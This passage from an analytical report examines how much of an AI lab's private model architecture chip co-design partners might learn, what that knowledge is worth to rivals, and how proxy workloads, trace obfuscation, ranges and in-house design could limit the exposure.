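The stolen files described Google's TPUs and GPU systems, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The charges didn't concern the architecture of Gemini or any other model.

The case is still relevant because a chip team may store hardware and model secrets together, as Google does in the database behind its TPU architects' AI assistant. A thief who copied such a database from a chip partner could learn about both the chip and the models it was designed for.

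Other cases also concern hardware. In February 2026 US prosecutors charged three engineers with taking trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, including files about processor security, and sending some of them to Iran. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted three people for allegedly taking details of the newest manufacturing process at TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer. One of them had left TSMC for one of its equipment suppliers. The process details would reveal nothing about an AI model.

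The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. This is closer to a theft of architecture than the Ding case was, but it didn't involve a chip partner.

Some US lawmakers doubt that chip suppliers protect themselves well enough against spies. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026), three committee chairmen asked Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the company's security and his dealings with an executive of Megaspeed, a data-center company. They described the Megaspeed executive as a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset. Huang has denied sharing secrets, and lawmakers who interviewed him called him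 evasive, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's Jensen Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026). These allegations concern a chip supplier and are not evidence that an AI lab's architecture has leaked.

### DeepSeek and its chip suppliers

Two reports from early 2026 show how closely a lab and a chip maker can work together even when the lab doesn't help design the chip. In the first, published in January, Reuters described a letter to the US commerce secretary from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Moolenaar wrote that documents obtained from Nvidia showed its engineers helping DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. The help involved fitting DeepSeek's algorithms and software to Nvidia's hardware.

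Moolenaar was concerned that American expertise had strengthened a Chinese lab whose models the Chinese military later used. He acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped DeepSeek, and that Nvidia had treated the lab as an ordinary commercial customer.

Information probably flowed the other way as well, since engineers can't do much to speed up a training run without seeing which operations it performs. Nvidia's engineers may therefore have learned parts of DeepSeek's architecture before the public did. Any head start was short, because DeepSeek published the design of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, at the end of the year the documents covered.

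The second report concerns the next model, DeepSeek-V4. In February 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had given early access to Huawei and other Chinese chip makers but not to Nvidia or AMD, which gave the Chinese companies several weeks' head start in adapting their software. Reuters described this as a break with the normal practice of showing major models to the leading American chip makers before release.

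If that is normal practice, chip makers often see a complete architecture early. OpenAI, for example, worked with Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Groq to make its gpt-oss models run well on their chips in time for the models' release in August 2025. But OpenAI published those models' weights, as DeepSeek usually does with its own models. For an open model, early access mainly affects which chips run it well at release. A lab that keeps its models private would be sharing architectural details that its competitors might not otherwise learn for years, so these examples don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI gives chip makers the same access to Claude or the models behind ChatGPT.

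### Whether an architecture has leaked through co-design

None of these cases shows a private model's architecture leaking to a rival through chip co-design. The FTC had access to internal documents, and its published findings don't include such a case either.

This is only modest evidence that it hasn't happened. A company that had copied a rival's architecture would have no reason to announce it, and the lab might never find out. Similar models wouldn't prove copying, because labs all read the same published research. A chip designer's remark about how many experts a model has would leave much less evidence than a thousand stolen files.

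The closest well-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing its architecture. That July, SemiAnalysis reported that the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts, two of which process each token. In a March 2024 speech, Huang said OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, and Nvidia used a mixture-of-experts model of that size to show how fast its new chips were.

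OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's chips, so Huang could have known the real number. He could also have been repeating what the press had reported for months. OpenAI didn't confirm the figures, and SemiAnalysis didn't name its sources, who might have worked at OpenAI, Microsoft, a hardware supplier or somewhere else.

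## How much architecture knowledge is worth to a rival

A rival that learned a lab's architecture could use it to train an equally good model for less money, or a better one for the same money. Researchers can at least roughly estimate that saving for many design ideas. They have also tried to work out how much of AI's progress comes from better architectures, and how much from better data and training methods and more computing power.

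### Measuring a design idea

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an idea cuts the computing needed to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function, f(C). If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). To find f, researchers train models with and without the idea and compare how much computing each method needs to reach the same loss, a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text.

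A gain of f saves this share of the training bill:

1 − 1 ÷ f

Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that mixture of experts cuts the computing needed to train a model by a factor of about 2. Suppose a rival that didn't know about the technique planned to spend $1 billion on a training run. Using it would save the rival $500 million, or let it spend the full $1 billion on a model that would otherwise have cost $2 billion. An idea that cut computing by a factor of only 1.1 would still save $91 million.

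Real rivals would usually save less, because they already have good ideas of their own. The largest open models use experts, so a competitor would save almost nothing by learning that Claude does too. The gains from different improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from several improvements, they got 21.7x, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9x.

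Some gains grow with scale, so an idea can be worth far more to a rival with a large computing budget than to one with a small budget. In the same study, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers lowered the target loss.

### How much progress comes from architecture

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time, and found that most were worth less than a factor of 2. They also trained transformers and LSTMs of up to 29 million weights and extrapolated the results to the computing budgets of 2023:

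| Change | Estimated gain by 2023 | Type of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | Architecture |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | Training recipe |
| Smaller improvements, including experts | 2.6× | Both |
| Total | About 3,360× | |

Much of architecture's apparent value is already public. The transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and Google published it in 2017. The later advances the study covers, apart from the balance between model size and training data, together contribute less than a factor of 3.

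The total is very uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two scaling trends by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the method extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, which left a large part of the question open.

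For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took an openly published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data brought a gain of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes brought 3.7. The recipes included optimizers and learning schedules as well as architecture, so architecture's own share must have been smaller than 3.7.

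These experiments were also small, and Patel and Han think that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They argue that model research has helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. A model that becomes unstable or runs out of memory at large scale can't use a bigger budget, and a compute-equivalent gain measured on small models doesn't include this benefit. Architecture probably matters more at the frontier than the factor of 3.7 suggests, but nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale.

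Another approach is to compare finished models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Progress shared across the industry was worth a factor of 7.5, while the training compute of the best models grew about 5,000-fold.

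Mertens and colleagues found that some companies use computing power much better than others. But this "secret sauce" includes data, fine-tuning and engineering as well as architecture. Microsoft had the highest factor, about 60 times that of small developers, and Epoch AI cites its Phi models as a good example of what synthetic training data can do. DeepSeek, which has published some of the most influential architectures, had a factor of only 2.3. This suggests the companies' advantages on this benchmark came mostly from data.

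This evidence largely misses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly equal loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

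Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data the same way. He sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later training and reasoning. If so, a competitor that believed the leaked figures for GPT-4's layers and experts in 2023 would have missed most of what improved OpenAI's models afterwards. OpenAI may still have changed the architecture to make its models cheaper to run, which the loss wouldn't show.

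### The case that the knowledge is valuable

The labs behave as if technical information matters to rivals. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the loss of OpenAI's models gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and noted that labs rarely share such data.

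None of these statements was specifically about architecture. Both companies published their loss curves once they saw a safety reason to, which suggests that they saw only limited value in keeping them secret.

A stronger argument is that compute-equivalent gain counts only training, while some of the best architectural ideas, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention, make a model cheaper to serve. If Llama-3-70B stored as little per layer as DeepSeek-V3 does, a single Jalapeño would have room for 16 users instead of four, each with a context of 128,000 tokens. As long as memory was still the limit, it could generate about 1,100 tokens a second instead of 300. The rival would have to train a new model to get this benefit, but a lab with hundreds of millions of users would recover that cost quickly. DeepSeek published its idea, but a lab that kept an equally good one private would have a secret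 worth protecting.

Knowing what worked also spares a rival some expensive experiments. For example, DeepSeek's larger comparison of models with and without two-token prediction used about 7% as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3's training. DeepSeek-V3's published cost was $5.6 million and the test models were smaller, so the comparison should have cost less than about $400,000. At the same proportion, testing one design choice for a $1 billion model would cost up to $73 million.

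The saving is largest for ideas that look bad in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may not recognize a scale-dependent improvement until they have used a lot of compute on it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts gains only 1.1 in a small run but 4 in one that is 100,000 times larger. A rival that tested such an idea only at small scale might well drop it. Learning that Anthropic or OpenAI had kept the idea in its largest model would give the rival good reason to run a larger test.

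### The case that it is worth less

Much of what a rival might want to know is already public. Amazon published the architecture of Ergo, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba publish theirs. The recipes that Patel and Han tested, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, were all open. So a rival would gain only by learning how a private architecture differs from the best public one. Outsiders don't know how large those differences are at Anthropic or OpenAI. For example, they can't tell how many important inventions OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark contains, if any.

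An architecture is also hard to exploit without the training recipe. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, some models used computing power 41 times more efficiently than others, though the company's researchers presumably knew the architecture of all of them. Some of that gap comes from models built for special purposes, but it still suggests that a rival could copy a good model's architecture exactly and end up with a mediocre model.

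The rival may not want an exact copy anyway. The general design would transfer much better than the exact numbers, because a lab chooses its layer sizes and number of experts to suit its own budget, customers and chips. Dimensions that fill Trainium's arithmetic units might waste part of a TPU, and a model that OpenAI splits across 128 Jalapeños might run badly on a smaller group of GPUs.

Rivals can also discover ideas themselves, at varying speeds. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute. Anthropic may have taken longer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did too in late 2025. He suggests both companies may have benefited from the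 same training method about a year apart. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI help with research. But if nostalgebraist is right, a capable lab needed a year to get the full benefit of a method that every competitor knew existed, which would make the details of how to apply a method more valuable than the news that it works.

### How long the advantage lasts

A compute-equivalent gain can be converted into time. If training becomes r times more efficient each year through ordinary progress, an idea with a gain of f is worth this many years of that progress:

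log f ÷ log r

Estimates of r vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of around 3 or 4 a year, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues for 16 to 60. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

| Ordinary progress per year | Head start from a gain of 1.2 | Head start from a gain of 2 |
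|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.2 months | 12 months |
| 3× | 2.0 months | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 1.0 month | 3.6 months |
| 50× | 0.6 months | 2.1 months |

Most single changes in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had a gain of less than 2x. On Epoch AI's best guess, a rival that stole one typical architectural improvement would therefore advance by less than four months. The lab could keep its advantage for longer if the rival never found the idea, and several secrets together would be worth more. The calculation also ignores the time a rival needs to train a new model, and the stolen architecture could easily be out of date by the time training finishes.

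AI-assisted research could change these times a lot. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's loss data for METR, provides the most striking evidence of faster progress. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

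Loss depends on computing and data as well as on ideas, and the figures come from one company, so they don't show that secrets now last a seventh as long. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which the graph may not correct for, and that the test sample was small. He doubts that such problems explain the whole pattern.

Another explanation doesn't involve AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commentator on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and used two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a sudden burst of discoveries by AI. If it is right, some of OpenAI's ideas were up to two years old before a released model showed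 their effect. Anyone who heard about them in 2024, such as a chip designer planning for future models, could have had a much longer head start than the table suggests.

Still, AI is probably shortening the life of many secrets. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done. If a rival's researchers had the same help, they might rediscover in six months what used to take a year. AI agents are especially good at trying many small changes and measuring the results, which is how researchers find most minor architectural improvements.

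However, even a rival with thousands of AI agents doing research has to pay for a large training run to test an idea that shows its value only at large scale. AI may therefore make small secrets nearly worthless within months, while knowledge of what works in the largest models stays valuable for longer. AI also makes stolen information easier to use, since a coding model can turn a rough description of a new form of attention into working kernels.

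### What would be most valuable to learn

The following ranking is a judgement. Nobody has measured what these items are worth to a rival, and the order could differ for a particular company.

| Rank | What a chip team might learn | Likely value | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unreleased method, with evidence that it works at full scale | High | A rival can avoid large tests and may not find the idea through small ones |
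| 2 | Which designs failed, and why | Fairly high | Each answer can save an expensive experiment, and finished models don't show it |
| 3 | Plans for future models, including size, context length and timing | Moderate | A rival can adjust its own products and chip orders, but plans change |
| 4 | The full computation graph of a private model | Moderate | It includes any unpublished operations, but little of the training recipe |
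| 5 | The type of attention and number of experts | Usually low | Good public alternatives exist, unless the type is new |
| 6 | Exact layer sizes | Low | A rival has to choose sizes for its own budget and chips |
| 7 | Total memory and bandwidth needs | Very low | Many architectures have the same totals |

The training recipe would probably rank above most of this list, because much progress seems to come from data and reinforcement learning. It isn't in the table because a chip team rarely needs more than a few parts of it, such as number formats.

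Future plans are the hardest item to rank because their value depends on the rival. They would do little to help a rival train a better model, but a cloud company that sells both chips and models could use them to decide how much capacity to build and when to release its own products. Anthropic's plans might therefore be worth more to Amazon or Google than any single method, though they would be almost useless to a small lab.

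The amount of data a lab sends is a poor guide to what that data is worth to a rival. A trace with every matrix size in a model can run to millions of lines and still belong near the bottom of the table, while an engineer could reveal the top item in one sentence, such as "The new attention finally worked on the big run."

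## Reducing what the chip team sees

Chip designers need some facts about a lab's models, but the lab can choose how to supply them. In *MLCommons Chakra*, Sridharan, Badea and colleagues (2026) report that large cloud companies hesitate to share details of proprietary models, and often instead give selected partners a spreadsheet of representative parameters under a non-disclosure agreement. A spreadsheet hides the code and the order of operations, but partners can't run it, and Sridharan and colleagues say it makes the workload difficult to reproduce exactly. A lab can also send a stand-in program or an altered trace, or design the chip in-house so that fewer outsiders need the facts.

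### The weapons laboratories' stand-ins

US nuclear weapons laboratories faced this problem before AI labs. They wanted vendors to build supercomputers that ran their simulations well, but many of the simulation codes were classified or under export control. So the labs gave vendors proxy workloads, small programs that stress hardware the way the real code does. Richards (2017) says in *What is a proxy app and why should I care?* that these programs played a critical role in the government's research projects with chip and computer makers. The latest of those projects was worth $430 million and included AMD, IBM, Intel and Nvidia.

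The best-known proxy is LULESH, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory's *Hydrodynamics Challenge Problem* says LULESH's reference code came from a production program that simulates materials deforming under shock. LULESH handles one material and one problem, an idealized explosion with a known exact solution. The laboratory's *Livermore Unstructured Lagrangian Explicit Shock Hydrodynamics* says LULESH still represents the numerical methods, data movement and programming style of a full code such as ALE3D. It also keeps the lookup tables that an irregular mesh needs, although the default test uses a regular one. A vendor can learn from LULESH how such a code uses memory, but nothing about the weapons or materials that the laboratory simulates.

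LULESH matches the real codes well in some respects and poorly in others. It helped Livermore discover that allocating and freeing memory was slow on some systems, and the laboratory then changed the memory software in Ares, one of its full codes. But Richards warns that LULESH doesn't represent how codes with irregular meshes communicate between processors, so a vendor that used it to size a network could get the size wrong.

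A small test problem can also mislead. Livermore's engineers rewrote part of a particle-transport code to process several numbers per instruction. One calculation then ran 2.3 times as fast on a small problem but only 3% faster on a large one, which was already using about 90% of the memory bandwidth.

The Exascale Computing Project's *Quantitative Performance Assessment* (2019) compared several proxies with their parent codes, including miniQMC with QMCPACK. Such a comparison requires access to both programs. A chip partner would have only the proxies, so the AI lab would have to check them itself.

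Richards also describes proxies as a way to start a conversation about which parts of a code the programmers can change. In an AI partnership, the lab's answers to follow-up questions could easily reveal more than the proxy does.

A harmless proxy is harder to write for a language model than for a weapons code. Livermore could remove the sensitive physics and keep most of the program's demands on the hardware. But a language model's demands on the hardware depend largely on its layer sizes, attention and experts, which the lab wants to hide.

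### Mystique

Meta has built a tool, Mystique, that makes stand-ins automatically (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It records one step of a real model's work, which usually takes less than a second. The recording lists each operation and the shapes and number formats of its inputs and outputs. Mystique then generates a program that runs the same operations in the same order on random numbers.

Replacing the real values with substitutes hides the weights and the users' data, and it usually works for speed tests because the values rarely affect the speed. An exception is a lookup in a large table, where the values determine which parts of memory the chip reads. Mixture-of-experts models probably need similar care, since the values determine which experts process each token.

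Liang and colleagues compared four workloads with their replays on a single GPU:

| Workload | Original time | Part Mystique could replay | Replay | Error on that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | 14.9 ms | 14.9 ms | 14.1 ms | 5.4% |
| Image recognition | 64.4 ms | 64.4 ms | 70.7 ms | 9.8% |
| Speech recognition | 316.3 ms | 239.3 ms | 229.1 ms | 4.3% |
| Recommendation | 65.9 ms | 59.9 ms | 58.4 ms | 2.5% |

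The errors are small, but they exclude operations that Mystique didn't support. The speech replay took 28% less time than the whole original workload. On 64 GPUs, the replay of a recommendation model took 10% longer than the original and used 13% less memory bandwidth. None of these workloads is a large language model.

Custom operations are the hardest to replay, and they may also be the ones a lab most wants to protect. The trace contains their inputs and outputs, but Mystique can't run them without their code. A lab with a new form of attention would have to give the vendor that code, leave the operation out, or substitute a public operation that runs at a similar speed.

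Liang and colleagues suggested such substitutions to protect intellectual property, but they hadn't built the feature. They passed traces to the replay program unchanged. Intel, Nvidia and AMD had already used the resulting benchmarks, so they may well have seen real operation sizes from Meta's models.

### Chakra

Meta also started Chakra, a standard format for traces. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf speed benchmarks, now runs the project with more than 40 members. PyTorch and Nvidia's NeMo software can both produce Chakra traces. MLCommons' *Chakra Comes of Age* (2026) says a software company can share a trace with a hardware vendor "without requiring either side to exchange proprietary IP".

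This is a fair description of the weights, training data and source code, which a Chakra trace leaves out, but it is misleading about the architecture. A detailed trace contains the operations' sizes and dependencies, so it reveals at least as much as an unlabelled list of operations and can come close to a full computation graph. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that traces made before a model runs on a particular system "closely resemble the model itself".

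Even total operation counts can reveal details of a model's architecture. Sridharan and colleagues published counts for DeepSeek-MoE, an open model. In their training run, each GPU performed 896 attention operations and 1,728 exchanges of the type that carries tokens to and from experts. If every layer had experts and needed two exchanges per attention operation, there would be 1,792 exchanges. The actual number is 27/28 of that. The simplest explanation is that the model has 28 layers and one of them has no experts, which matches DeepSeek's design.

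Traces of a model serving users can reveal its architecture even more directly. Chakra can record how many tokens each expert received as a list with one number per expert, so the length of the list is the number of experts.

The format lets a lab give only the duration of each computation, without its size. A network designer could still use such a trace, because it shows when each message starts and how large it is. It would be much less useful to someone designing arithmetic units, since the durations apply to the chip that produced them.

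Sridharan and colleagues also found that, for seven language models, the computation and communication times reconstructed from Chakra traces closely matched the original profiles, although the reconstruction excludes idle time. When they replayed only the communication from a 43-billion-parameter GPT model on 32 GPUs, the ten largest operations ran at between 78% and 129% of their original bandwidth. Nine of the ten ran faster because they no longer competed with computation for memory. A lab that shares only part of a workload should expect errors of this kind.

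The replays were accurate enough to help one vendor find communication operations that could run in parallel, which doubled the performance of that communication.

Chakra's designers put accuracy ahead of concealment. A trace of a large workload can take up several gigabytes, but Sridharan and colleagues rejected aggressive summarizing because it would make simulations less accurate. The detail they preserve also makes a model identifiable.

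### Synthetic and compressed traces

Meta (2023) planned to use a generative AI model to produce representative traces and obscure the sensitive parts. *LayerDAG* (Li, Shitole and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed version of this idea. It states that sharing a real trace could leak private information about a model's architecture. Its coauthors Sridharan and Krishna also lead the Chakra project.

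LayerDAG learns from a collection of real graphs and generates new ones with similar statistics. It builds each graph in stages, determining at each stage how many operations to add, what type they are and how they connect to earlier ones. The lab would send the chip team the new graphs and keep the real ones private.

LayerDAG generates graphs of up to about 400 operations, while Chakra's trace of a Llama-3-70B training run on eight GPUs has about 185,000 operations per GPU. This gap matters less than it seems because a language model repeats nearly the same layer many times. A bigger concern is that the generated graphs may not conceal the originals. Li and colleagues tested whether the graphs were realistic and helped predict performance, which doesn't establish concealment. If a lab trained the generator on only a few of its own models, the output could reproduce their most distinctive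 parts. MLCommons says the Chakra group is working on this kind of obfuscation.

*Safer Program Behavior Sharing through Trace Wringing* (Dangwal, Cui and colleagues, 2019) offers a firmer guarantee. Its method compresses a record of a program's memory accesses into a fixed number of bits and generates a new record from them, so the recipient can't learn more about the original than those bits contain. With a few thousand to tens of thousands of bits, the new records behaved similarly to the originals in simulations of a processor's cache. A known type of attack on encryption keys yielded nothing useful when run on the new records.

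Such a limit could protect weights or users' conversations, but it would do little to protect an architecture, which takes up far less space. Twenty dimensions of 16 bits each come to 320 bits, so nearly everything in DeepSeek-V3's list of matrix sizes could fit within the limit.

*Context-Aware Privacy-Optimizing Address Tracing* describes a later method that produces much more useful traces and can leak as little as zero bits of sensitive information. But programmers have to mark the private user input. A lab can't mark its architecture in the same way, because the architecture shapes nearly every operation in the trace.

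### Ranges, decoys and public models

A lab can give a range when an exact figure would reveal too much. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70,272 bytes of KV cache per token, and the factors of that number suggest 61 layers. Suppose DeepSeek had told a chip partner only that the figure was between 50,000 and 100,000 bytes. Even a partner that knew how much each layer stores could conclude only that the model had between 44 and 86 layers. But if the partner designed for the top of the range, the chip would have 42% more memory for the cache than the model needs.

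The lab also has to be careful when it updates a range. If it gives 50,000 to 100,000 bytes in one quarter and 65,000 to 130,000 in the next, and the model hasn't changed, the partner knows the true figure is between 65,000 and 100,000.

Rounding matrix sizes can have smaller drawbacks. In DeepSeek-V3's layers, every matrix dimension except 576 is a multiple of 256, and that exception helps reveal the model's compressed attention. Rounding it up to 768 would barely change the predicted amount of arithmetic, because the matrix contains less than 1% of the weights the model uses for each token. But it would overstate the KV cache by a third, so the lab would have to give the cache size separately. The chip team could still infer compression from the next matrix, which expands the cached numbers.

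A lab could also send decoys. If it sent eight equally plausible configurations without saying which was real, a rival that obtained them would have a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly. However, the partner might design for the wrong one. Google found that extra on-chip memory helped some models with fewer than 64 experts, but not models with more. If several decoys had 32 experts and the real model had 256, the partner could devote chip area to memory that the lab can't use well. The partner's engineers might also notice which configuration the lab asks about most, and the first detailed bug report would probably reveal which one is real. No lab has publicly described using decoys.

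More simply, a lab could ask its partner to optimize for a scaled-up public model, such as DeepSeek-V3 with twice as many weights and four times the context length. The partner would learn roughly how the lab expects its models to grow, but not their exact dimensions. The Chakra group has published traces of GPT-3, Llama, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE that could serve as a starting point.

OpenAI's results with Jalapeño suggest this can work well. The chip beat Nvidia's Blackwell on three open models that OpenAI hadn't designed for it, so a partner could probably have built a good chip with public models as its targets. Still, Liang and colleagues warn that production models can perform very differently from the open versions they resemble. Sridharan and colleagues add that vendors who rely on public benchmarks can optimize too much for them. The risk is greatest for a lab that has invented something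 public models lack.

A completely artificial workload can also expose real hardware problems. Sridharan and colleagues created a trace that imitated the network traffic of a mixture-of-experts model and ran it on a physical network of four switches. Two types of traffic that worked well separately slowed each other down when mixed. But Keysight's *MLCommons Chakra From Traces to Test* says that random traffic misses such problems, because real patterns depend on the model's architecture and how engineers divide it among chips. Keysight sells network-testing products that use Chakra, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the experiment supports it.

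### What an accurate stand-in has to keep

Some disclosure is unavoidable because an accurate stand-in must have the same bottlenecks as the real model. In the roofline model, the time for one step depends on F, the number of operations, and D, the number of bytes moved. If the stand-in gives the right time for every chip the partner might build, the partner can simulate a chip with extremely fast memory, so that only arithmetic limits the speed, and calculate F from the time. It can find D the same way by simulating extremely fast arithmetic. By repeating this with different numbers of users, the partner can separate weight traffic from KV cache traffic.

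The partner therefore learns roughly how many weights the model uses per token and how much cache each user needs. A lab can't hide these figures without making the stand-in inaccurate for some possible chip. But very many architectures share the same figures, so the lab can still hide much of its model's design.

Experts are harder to disguise. Suppose a stand-in for DeepSeek-V3 had twice as many experts, each half as wide, and the same shared expert:

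| | Real model | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen per token | 8 of 256 | 16 of 512, half as wide |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | About the same |
| Share of these experts that 32 users need | 64% | 64% |
| Network traffic per token in each layer with experts | 194 KB | 366 KB |

The stand-in would work well for a memory designer, but a network designer using it would plan for nearly twice the real traffic. To prevent that, the lab would have to give the network designer the true traffic figure. Anyone who knew both that figure and the model's width could then work out that each token uses nine experts.

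The lab could send separate stand-ins to the memory and network designers, but the designers work on the same chip and would probably notice the difference. A design that depends on the total number of experts, as Google's on-chip memory experiment did, requires the lab to share even more detail. A lab that wants a good general-purpose chip can therefore disclose much less than one that wants a chip closely fitted to its next model.

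### Moving the design inside

A lab that employs the chip's architects can show them its real models without revealing them to another company. OpenAI did this for Jalapeño's core design, and because it also writes its own kernels, it can keep most performance problems inside the company too. Using the real models also avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with every kind of stand-in.

Anthropic is now taking a similar route. In August 2026 it confirmed that it would develop a custom chip and design it together with its future models, as SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reports. It was recruiting processor designers and verification specialists, who check that a design works before manufacture. According to a job posting, Anthropic planned simulations in which Claude could learn to test new chip designs.

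Secrecy doesn't appear to be the main reason for the project. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) describes it as a response to a shortage of processors, and *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) emphasizes the price of Nvidia's products. Keeping architectural details inside the company would be a useful side effect.

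That benefit will take time. OpenAI began hiring its chip team in mid-2024 and planned its first deployment for the end of 2026. At the same pace, Anthropic's first chips would arrive around early 2029, although better AI design tools could speed this up. Anthropic also has commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run into the 2030s. If it wants future Trainium chips to suit Claude, it will still need to tell Annapurna something about Claude.

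### What outside companies still see

Even a lab that does its own core design needs other companies to make the chip and often to run it:

| Company | What it receives | What this suggests about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation partner | A detailed description of the chip, with its speed and power targets | Preferred number formats, memory needs and how many chips work together |
| Foundry | The finished layout and the size of the order | Little more than a published specification would |
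| Memory supplier | The capacity, speed and quantity of memory | A loose upper limit on model size |
| Board and rack maker | Power, cooling and cabling requirements | How many chips share a fast network |
| Data-center operator | The working machines | Patterns of power use and traffic, some of which encryption can't hide |

The implementation partner usually sees the most before manufacture. What Broadcom sees includes Jalapeño's network, the part of a chip for which a disguised mixture-of-experts model works least well. But OpenAI could ask Broadcom for a link that carries 600 gigabytes a second without explaining how it calculated that figure.

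The partner also needs to know how much power the chip will draw under heavy load. For this, the lab can supply an open model instead of its own, or a simple program that keeps the arithmetic units and memory as busy as possible.

A foundry has even less need for a model. Its engineers could measure from the layout how much of the chip is used for memory and how much for arithmetic. They would learn about as much as outsiders learned from OpenAI's published description of Jalapeño, but many months earlier.

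The press has reported that Samsung may manufacture Anthropic's chip. If Samsung only makes the chip, it shouldn't learn much about Claude. It could learn more if it also helped with the physical design or supplied the memory. For example, a very large order for high-capacity memory would suggest that Anthropic expected to serve larger models or longer contexts. Samsung could benefit from learning Anthropic's plans early because it develops its own AI models and sells memory to other accelerator makers.

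Anthropic will be adding suppliers without removing any until the new chip replaces one it already uses. Its total exposure could therefore rise at first, although each new supplier should need less information than Annapurna does.

### The lab's own hardware staff

An in-house chip team also adds a group of employees who know about future models. They may learn more than an outside partner would, because they can talk to the researchers directly and nobody has to prepare a stand-in for the real model. An architect who later left for Nvidia or Google would remember much of what they learned. Linwei Ding was a Google employee when he stole the company's chip secrets.

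AI could reduce the number of people who need to know confidential details about the chip and future models. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that Anthropic is finding out how much its models can help it design chips. If Claude can do much of the testing and circuit work, Anthropic may need a smaller team. But engineers would have to give Claude access to the chip design, and perhaps to details of future models, so someone who stole a login to the system running Claude could see more than the files of a single engineer.

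The lab can also give its own staff stand-ins for the real model. The few architects who decide how much memory and arithmetic capacity the chip has may need the real model, but a verification engineer checking a multiplication circuit can work with random matrices.

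## Contracts and staffing rules that limit use

A chip supplier has to learn something about a lab's models, even if the lab sends only ranges and proxy workloads. Contracts can limit what the supplier does with that information, and staffing rules can limit which engineers receive it.

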